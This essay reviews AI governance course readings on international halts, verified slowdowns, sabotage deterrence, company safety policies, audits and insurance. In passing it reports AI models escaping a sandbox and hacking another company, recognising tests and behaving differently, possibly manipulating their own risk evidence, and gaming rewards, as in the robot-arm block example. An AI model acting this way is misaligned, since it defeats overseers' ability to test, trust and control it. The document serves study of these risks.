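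Asked about the same treaty, Kokotajlo said an AI deal would be similar in that a leading power would restrain itself to get it. He also named two differences that should make an AI deal more attractive. He thought AI systems were more likely than not to turn on their owners under current conditions, while nuclear weapons are very unlikely to. And a president might be able to use superintelligence to become dictator at home, but could hardly do so with a nuclear arsenal. These differences help only if leaders believe in them, and leaders would have to be convinced without a demonstration like Hiroshima.

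His preferred comparison is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two sides distrusted each other and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, yet their staffs constantly discussed who would do what. The comparison helps show how a deal might run from day to day, but it is less encouraging about whether one will happen, because in 1941 both countries were being attacked and didn't need to be persuaded that the enemy existed.

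### Plan S: stop frontier development

In the 2026 course, BlueDot Impact's *Face off* tells participants to assume that international coordination is possible, where they previously started from the cautious coalition. They choose between a moratorium, called Plan S, and verified progress, called Plan A. The names come from the AI Futures Project's five-plan scenario, *AI 2040*. Its Plan B, a US-led coalition against China, is the closest to the 2023 strategy, according to the description in SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*.

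The scenario's team wrote up both plans but recommends Plan A. The course adds the treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) so that students also hear from people who support the shutdown. The treaty begins with an agreement between the United States and China, whose representatives form an executive council. The two countries draw in others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions if necessary.

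Intelligence agencies and police then look for the chips that already exist. Any group of chips above the treaty's limit of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be moved to a monitored facility. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip limit fits these thresholds fairly well. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP but almost five years to reach 10²⁴.

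The treaty's most unusual provision bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this ban but think it necessary. Even if algorithms become only three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

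They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use ordinary intelligence work. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. These measures would surely catch a large company that continued the banned research, but a few people with a promising idea and no need for a data centre would be much harder to find. The authors accept that a new approach to AI that needed little compute could defeat their chip controls.

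Under the treaty, members apply export controls to countries that stay outside it. The coalition's main rival, the intended target of such controls in 2023, now helps to enforce them. If the controls fail, members can impose sanctions and finally disrupt the project.

Restarting would require, among other things:

- an alignment field that has solved relevant problems for years
- agreement among experts that its methods work on superintelligence
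- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of models
- a cautious development project under global monitoring.

Scher and colleagues say that the details are open to debate and that meeting such conditions could take decades. The plan's hardest requirement is therefore that governments keep up an expensive ban through many changes of leadership, even though the ban itself prevents anyone from seeing the danger. Because honest developers would have stopped, even a slow secret project could overtake them. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to compare the risk of such a project with the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

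The plan has the advantage of simplicity, since it is easier to confirm that a machine is idle than that it is doing something safe. *ai 2040 transparency plan* points out that governments could enforce a ban on large-scale AI research through declarations of compute and physical inspections, without giving one another digital access to their algorithms.

### Plan A: slow down and publish everything

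Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of *AI 2040* in July 2026. The authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement.

Kokotajlo explained the plan through four principles. The first is to buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The second is total transparency about research, with companies publishing how they train their models while their customers' conversations stay private. The third is to spread AI widely, which transparency makes much easier because other companies and countries can catch up. The fourth is to keep the progress reversible in case the deal collapses.

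Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check, without a global regulator. The paper argues that this is feasible because about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. It estimates that the first inspection hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

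Under Plan A, AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when the countries would pause at systems that outperform the best human experts. Very large numbers of these systems would then work on alignment at perhaps 100 times human speed. If they succeeded, development would continue to superintelligence. If not, the pause could last indefinitely. Plan S starts with a long halt, whereas Plan A halts at a much higher level of ability, when AI can help more but a mistake is more dangerous. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo gave about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe and compared the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he thought every alternative was worse.

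#### The dry tinder problem

Chips keep accumulating while Plan A holds back improvements in software. If the deal then breaks down, whoever resumes the race has far more compute than before. Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry tinder.

The scenario's compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and by another factor of 100 by 2040. Its authors estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 therefore speeds up as follows:

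| Deal breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 5² = 25 | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 5⁴ = 625 | About 14 hours |

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need a regular encrypted message from the other side to keep working. If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy its new data centres, and the race would return to roughly where it stood before.

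Forethought doubts that this would work. A country would have to detect cheating and respond within days, perhaps hours, against an opponent who had prepared for it. It would also have to want to respond. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep them and join the race. Destruction would be immediately and enormously expensive, since it would have to extend to chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy. It might not stop the United States, which could already have copied the best model elsewhere. China would choose it only if its leaders were still convinced that a fast race would probably end in disaster for everybody.

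*ai 2040 is it actually a deal* adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar gives a clear signal that missiles are in the air. For AI, the signal might come from a panel of experts who rarely agree. The critique also objects that Plan A has no procedure to settle disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, the countries stop a practice when a majority, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be a big improvement on the present and invited better suggestions. That reply is partly fair, but a government about to put its economy within a rival's reach would surely want to know the rules first.

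Forethought's alternative is to freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that new software leaks more easily than hardware and may produce systems whose reasoning is harder to follow. This still seems the safer place to start, because governments could build more data centres later if it turned out badly, whereas few would agree to demolish existing ones.

### What both plans need

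Plan A and Plan S both need an American president and a Chinese leader who agree about the danger and can make their countries act on it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the United States "is not a unitary executive machine". Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls federal funding, and courts would hear the lawsuits. The objection applies at least as strongly to Plan S, which would have to withstand these constraints for longer.

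Participants in the exercise may reject both plans if they name a shared premise they disagree with. They also consider what governments would need to build before a crisis. Either plan would require a register of chips, tested inspection equipment and officials on both sides who already know one another. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. In BlueDot Impact's *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, participants also read a statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development. None of these measures commits anyone to a halt, so people who disagree about Plan S could support them.

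### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might restrain one another even if they refuse to sign agreements. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They argue that any state that tries to build superintelligence threatens its rivals, because losing control of the system would endanger everyone and keeping control may allow the state to dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to attempt it.

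Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could escalate from covert hacking that spoils a training run to missile strikes on a data centre. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers, but that to keep it stable, states should explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others see enough of what happens inside. Their strategy also includes keeping chips away from terrorists and making more of them at home, so it would restrain a bid for dominance without ending ordinary competition.

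The main attraction of deterrence is that it needs much less trust than either treaty. But a state can only sabotage projects it can find. If it detected 80 per cent of dangerous projects and disabled 80 per cent of those, 36 per cent would still go ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that the arrangement is stable only while projects are highly visible and easy to disrupt. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to see inside projects and interfere with them. Companies have strong reasons to improve their security, and methods that needed fewer chips would make projects harder to detect.

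It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is a single event, but AI companies improve their models all the time, and a bid for dominance may look much like ordinary product development. BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* raises this problem and adds that sabotage delays progress without preventing it. Sabotage would then have to be repeated, risking retaliation each time. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under this arrangement and low under an international halt.

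MAIM is also less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction deters a first strike by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on striking before the rival has attacked anyone. A government that feared falling behind might strike too early. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that merely pursuing a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act before it is too late.

Treaties do not avoid the problem entirely, since MIRI's also allows disruption as a last resort. But a treaty would define the violation beforehand and give the accused country a way to show that it had not committed one. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of what might happen without an agreement than as a reason not to seek one.

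### Is there really a race?

Much of this debate assumes that the United States and China are racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, an optional reading in the 2026 course. According to BlueDot Impact's summary, he argues that the story of an AI race rests on thin evidence and is partly self-fulfilling. If each government believes the other is racing, both have a reason to speed up, and each then sees what looks like proof that it was right. The American plan that Opinio Juris criticised could start such a cycle whatever China originally intended.

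The usual view is that states' intentions have little effect on whether they race to develop AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that because states have no higher authority to protect them, they compete for their own security even if they have no wish to dominate. In introducing Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy, BlueDot Impact similarly tells participants that any proposal will fail if it assumes that states won't race.

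This answer explains why a race could start but does not show that governments are already in one. The huge investments that Hendrycks and colleagues cite come largely from companies, which may be racing one another for customers. Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty because they fear a race, wrote that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. A government that does not take superintelligence seriously may not be racing to build it either, although it could still want better weapons and a stronger economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point is therefore stronger against the claim that China is about to win a race to superintelligence than against the broader claim that the two countries compete over AI.

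The difference affects what the United States could safely do alone. Scher and colleagues think that if it paused unilaterally, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Kokotajlo now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules, arguing that slowing the leader also slows a follower who learns from it. Both could be right, because catching up with a published method is easier than going beyond it. If Chinese developers closed the gap and then slowed down, the United States would have lost its lead but gained some time. If they kept going at full speed, the case that they are racing would be much stronger.

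## Company safety policies and outside checks on them

AI companies can also restrain themselves without a law or treaty. BlueDot Impact's 2023 course covered this idea in part of a single week, *Unit 7*, on "additional proposals". The unit's hour of main readings included OpenAI's Charter, the announcement of OpenAI's capped-profit company, and an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies could do.

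In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. In 2019, it announced a plan to raise money while limiting what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. Karnofsky recommended alignment research, strong security, work on safety standards and less hype.

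Outsiders could do little to enforce these promises. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close to AGI, and it dropped the profit cap when it restructured in October 2025. But the course organisers had little else to assign. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September, as the course was ending. These policies state which capabilities would make a company add safeguards or stop.

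By 2024–25, BlueDot Impact had given the subject its own unit, with two and a half hours of main readings. It assigned several texts on "responsible scaling policies" and "preparedness frameworks", Anthropic's and OpenAI's names for their safety policies, and one on unconventional corporate structures. A shorter version of the unit took 80 minutes and kept four of the six readings. The next unit opened with Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

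The 2026 course starts with the evidence companies publish. In the spring, its first unit covered how evaluations are supposed to reduce risk and included a CSET article on how governments could act on companies' safety assessments. The article later became optional, and the Hugging Face incident took up more of the unit. In BlueDot Impact's *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, participants examine what OpenAI claims about GPT-6 Astra and how it presents those claims, including what it displays prominently and where its wording is vague. The second unit includes METR's survey of company policies.

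### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky's article describes a simple kind of promise. If a model can do X, the company will delay releasing or developing it until safeguard Y is in place. People who disagree about whether X will arrive in two years or twenty can still agree on this promise. A company whose models never become able to do X does not have to slow down.

To carry out the promise, a company needs a capability threshold, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, a required safeguard, and a condition for halting if the safeguard isn't ready. By the end of 2025, twenty companies had promised to publish such policies, and twelve had done so. METR checked which of these elements each of the twelve policies contained.

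| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of released models | 12 |
| Security against theft of models | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Only six of the policies included every element in the table: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia's policy included a condition for halting development but, according to METR, no capability thresholds.

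OpenAI's policy has two levels of danger, one that can halt a model's release and one that can halt its development. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The second rule covers dangers that exist before release, such as theft or an escape like the one in July 2026.

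A threshold also needs a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI asks how much more a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous one, a series of small improvements could add up to a very dangerous system without any model crossing the threshold.

### From a test result to a decision

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background.

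In a post explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick, easy tests it runs first. A model that failed these tests of theory would be unlikely to guide anyone through the practical work, but a pass is much less informative, because a person with a knowledgeable adviser may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic therefore supported a trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

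Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, or that it was high, so it decided to act as if its models had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards called ASL-3. These include classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, watches for attempts at misuse, and has tightened security to make its models harder to steal. In its current policy, Anthropic promises protections at least this strong.

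Anthropic's policy at the time required it to hold the model back if the safeguards were not ready. They were ready, so no halt was necessary.

The if-then approach worked fairly well here, partly because Anthropic could adopt ASL-3 at what it describes as a reasonable cost. A company would find it much harder to treat an uncertain result as a positive one if the required safeguard took a year to build or did not exist. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security that could stop the most skilled state hackers is "currently not possible".

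Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. Anthropic gives an example in which developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one:

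9 × 9 = 81

An 81-fold gain in a year would be easy to notice. But Anthropic would also have to judge how much of it came from automation rather than extra staff or chips, and few people outside the company could check that judgment.

### Tests, revisions and rivals

Dangerous abilities can stay hidden if testers do not try hard enough to find them. For example, a model may do badly on questions about pathogens because its developer trained it to refuse them, and a user who removes that training will get a more capable model than the one in the report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore stresses that a test must measure the ability it claims to measure. The critique *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies should at least explain what their results mean and which results would change their minds. Without that explanation, readers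 may not be able to tell whether a model's score is cause for concern.

Companies can also report a result accurately but play it down. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the models had become worse at handling risks of self-harm, which Anthropic had disclosed quietly, under a reassuring headline. It also found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and called this a pattern across frontier developers. Self-harm is not one of the catastrophic risks that the safety policies cover, but the case suggests why BlueDot Impact teaches participants to notice what a system card emphasizes as well as read its data.

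A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's policy cites this as a reason the company cannot guarantee that it will always be able to show its systems are safe from sabotage. The problem gets worse as AI takes over more of a company's work, because the models may then do much of the research and analysis behind their own risk assessments. Anthropic recommends that developers at that stage allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. This is good advice, but a company that has come to depend on those systems will find it hard to follow.

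Even a perfect safety test only has consequences if the company sticks to its own policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four from between September 2023 and May 2025 and five from between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that changes this fast, because a company that never updated its thresholds would be guarding against the wrong risks. But it also means the company can rewrite its policy whenever following it becomes expensive.

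The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its safety policy. The earlier version, summarised in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic tries to follow the industry recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

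Anthropic reasons that total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped and less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also promised to follow the recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

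The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author helped METR develop the original idea, recalls that one aim was to make companies build safeguards sooner. If a policy treated a model as unsafe to train without a certain safeguard, staff would have a strong reason to build it in time. Anthropic thinks this worked, and credits the policy with the development of its classifiers. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly didn't happen, partly because the test results were so ambiguous.

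*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow. GovAI welcomed the new public risk reports, though they still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. GovAI is probably right about honesty. But the earlier promise was valuable because it did not depend on what anyone else did, and a company that will stop only if its rivals stop cannot do much to reassure them.

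Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but each gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. A promise to slow down if the others do can solve this when the companies can see one another's behaviour. But they would have to verify claims about private research, which their competitors have good reason to keep secret.

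### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI then let in outside investigators. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days.

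Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also slowed some of its work and moved about 150 product engineers to security starting in April. It blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the changes in pace a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

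In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in ways to prevent harm was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. On 30 November he announced what Anthropic would do in response.

Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and security. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that more than 100 technical employees were moving from advancing the company's models to safety-related projects. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the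 frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half the lead of a company three months ahead. The more modest 14-day wait gives people some time to examine a model before it helps create its successor, but far less than Anthropic's own laboratory trial needed.

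Neither measure is quite an if-then commitment. Anthropic's leaders decided that they wanted a higher standard than the company had at the time, and they will also judge when the company has met it. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter pointed out that reassigning researchers was costly too. That suggests Anthropic is sincere, but it doesn't meet Adler's request for pacing that others can predict and verify.

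On the same day, OpenAI published a proposal to the industry, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that building smarter AI must continue. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on the limits and require safeguards before each increase in capability.

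A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a common measure. Stanciuc (2026) identified it as perplexity in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

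Perplexity is a single number that takes little compute to calculate, but a fair comparison would require every company to use the same text, and none could have trained on it. Like compute thresholds, perplexity could also miss gains from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

Some critics objected to companies setting the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but added that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not think the industry should police itself. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,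 replied that Anthropic speeds up the race to superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate".

Amodei also wants legal requirements, including outside testing. Anthropic's policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

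### Audits, certified regulators and insurance

In the 2026 course, BlueDot Impact offers three proposals for outside checks as optional reading.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who judges | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Usually the developer | An independent auditor | A critical report, with further consequences only if customers, investors or a regulator act on it |
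| Certified private regulators | Presumably the developer, through fees | A private body that the government has approved | The developer loses its certificate and the legal protection that comes with it |
| Mandatory liability insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | Higher premiums or no cover, and compensation if harm occurs |

Brundage et al. (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. An auditor with access to confidential records could compare what a company wrote in its policy with what it did. Clear policies would make that comparison easier. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to assess what twelve companies' policies commit them to.

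Under Anthropic's policy, once its models reach the threshold for automated research, at least one outside expert must review the company's risk report and publish the conclusions. The reviewer should have no major conflicts of interest and should see the report with few or no redactions, but Anthropic appoints the reviewer. Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require them. These evaluators could notice problems that never reach a written report, though they too need someone to act on what they find.

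The law professor Gabriel Weil objects to letting developers hire their own auditors. An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and if it wrongly approves a model, other people suffer most of the harm. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, which can arise even when everyone is honest.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes that the government license private regulators to set standards and certify developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Private regulators could probably hire experts and update their rules faster than a government agency. However, if developers can choose between regulators, the most lenient one may attract the most business. The government could withdraw that regulator's licence, but only if officials understood the field well enough to notice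 that it was too lenient.

Weil would instead make developers carry liability insurance and let the insurers assess them. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a better incentive than an auditor to assess risks accurately. A developer that no insurer would cover could not legally operate, so insurers would in effect decide when a company had to halt.

Insurers, like anyone held liable, can pay only a limited amount. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and the insurance covers up to $10 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $10 million, so the premium would reflect about 2 per cent of the risk. The paper *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* suggests punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. After a smaller accident, a court would charge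 the developer for the larger disaster it had risked. If such accidents had a one in ten chance of happening each year, the court would have to add $4.9 billion each time to cover the $490 million a year of uninsured expected damage.

To set that sum, a court would have to estimate how likely a disaster had been when none happened, using the same uncertain tests that left Anthropic unable to say whether its models had crossed a threshold. Insurers would face the same problem setting the first premiums, and would have hardly any past losses to learn from.

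Ball and Weil also disagree about whether lawsuits are part of the problem. Ball offers developers protection from some lawsuits as a reward for certification, while Weil relies on lawsuits to make insurers care about safety. Amodei sides with Weil, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. Developers may see little reason to volunteer for certification without some legal benefit, but if that benefit is protection from lawsuits, people harmed by a certified model could lose their claim against its developer even when the private regulator had made a mistake.

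## Which claims about risk the courses take for granted

An insurer that charges for a $500 billion AI disaster has to believe that one could happen. Most of the other policies in the governance courses also depend on risk premises, meaning claims about AI's dangers that have to be true for the policy to make sense. Six of these run through the reading lists:

1. AI will soon be far more capable than it is now.
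2. Preventing catastrophe deserves priority over harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions.
3. Alignment is hard, and developers may fail at it.
4. A few well-funded developers matter most.
5. Competition pushes companies and governments to cut corners.
6. The task is to control who does what with AI.

The 2026 course also gives a prominent place to the premises that AI could set off an intelligence explosion and that a small group could use AI to seize power.

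The table covers the three versions of the course whose reading lists survive. "Argued" means that core readings give reasons for the premise, and "assumed" means that they rely on it without giving any.

| Premise | 2023 course | 2024–25 course | 2026 course |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon be far more capable | Argued | Argued | Argued; disputed only in optional readings |
| Catastrophe comes before present harms | Assumed | Mostly assumed; other priorities in optional readings | Assumed |
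| Alignment is hard | Argued at length | Argued briefly | Mostly assumed; disputed in core readings for one Unit 5 question |
| A few developers matter most | Argued | Argued; disputed only in optional readings | Mostly assumed; disputed in core readings for another Unit 5 question |
| Competition cuts corners | Argued, and disputed in a core reading | Argued | Argued; disputed only in optional readings |
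| The task is control | Assumed | Assumed, though a core reading offers an alternative | Disputed in a core reading |
| Intelligence explosion | No separate reading | No separate reading | Argued and questioned in core readings |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | No separate reading | No separate reading | Argued briefly in core readings; main case optional |

The second premise has had the least scrutiny. BlueDot Impact introduced the 2023 course as a guide to "extreme risks from AI", and AI Safety Fundamentals used almost the same phrase for the next version. BlueDot Impact made the OECD and UNESCO principles, which cover matters such as fairness and human rights, optional in *How AI is Governed Today*, and did the same with the texts on poorer countries' concerns in its unit on proposals. Participants who did only the core readings could easily have missed the view that other harms should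 come first.

*AI governance needs a theory of victory*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, came closest to making an argument. It was a core reading in 2024–25 and became optional in 2026. It holds that governance should aim for a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, because any larger risk makes disaster almost certain if it lasts long enough. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the risk staying constant. A risk that started at 1 per cent and halved every year would add up to about 2 per cent over all time. The argument also does not settle how much present harm people should accept to lower the chance of extinction.

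### Arguing for the danger, then assuming it

In 2023, participants in one course spent two weeks on reasons to worry about AI before turning to policy. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* lists ten core readings for those weeks. One, on "specification gaming", collects examples of AI systems that earned high scores without doing the task. In one experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

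Another of the ten, Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, explains why tests may not reveal a problem like this in a more capable system. It compares developers to King Lear, who could not tell how his daughters would treat him once he gave up his power, because they had reason to flatter him while he held it. Developers face a similar problem when they test a system they can still switch off.

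None of the ten readings made a sustained case against the danger. Vael Gates's talk about interviews with AI researchers came closest, since some of the researchers did not accept the argument. BlueDot Impact told participants that there was "much uncertainty and debate about these issues", but the core readings clearly challenged only the fifth premise. In week 7, Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* questioned whether developers were really trapped in an arms race.

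The 2024–25 course made the case more briefly. BlueDot Impact's *The Promise and Perils of AI* assigned short introductions to risk and alignment alongside readings on AI's benefits, and the course page described alignment as an open technical question.

BlueDot Impact advises applicants to its 2026 course to have some familiarity with AI's risks, so participants learn to judge evidence instead of repeating the argument that AI is risky. In *Independent Evaluations*, participants look at METR's estimates of the longest tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. They ask whether the tasks are representative and what might break the trend. One essay argues that how dangerous an ability is depends on where people use it. In another, Helen Toner of CSET distinguishes uneven abilities from slow progress.

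Courses can now replace some of the old argument with real evidence. Participants in 2023 had the block-stacking and *King Lear* examples, while participants in 2026 can study models that broke out of a sandbox and hacked another company. But one incident during a hacking test does not show that alignment will fail in a much more capable system or that the failure would be catastrophic, two claims the 2023 readings at least tried to support.

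The 2026 course is better at getting participants to disagree. Those who reject a premise shared by Plans S and A must also say what follows from rejecting it. In BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, participants name two or three uncertainties that would significantly change their view of what should be done, and ask other people for the strongest argument against their plans.

Even so, the questions make some answers more likely than others. In a prompt about urgency, participants consider whether there are "years" or "months" to get this right. They also imagine that it is 2030 and an AI catastrophe has happened, and then that things have gone better than expected. They are not asked to imagine that AI has mattered less than they thought it would.

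Some of the best challenges also reach only part of the group, because each participant chooses one contested question in the fifth unit and may miss the readings for the others. Those who choose the question about slowing development read Nora Belrose, who is fairly optimistic about alignment and thinks a pause would deprive researchers of new models to learn from. Those who choose open models read about training on scattered consumer hardware, which makes a few big data centres less important. They also read a framework for measuring "marginal risk", the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do.

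### CSET's three questions

Participants get two tools for finding the assumptions in a proposal. CSET provides one in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a core reading in the third unit, which asks three things:

- Which risks does the proposal treat as important, and who should have primary oversight of frontier AI?
- Who would do the work, and are they able to?
- Would the proposed mechanism achieve its purpose?

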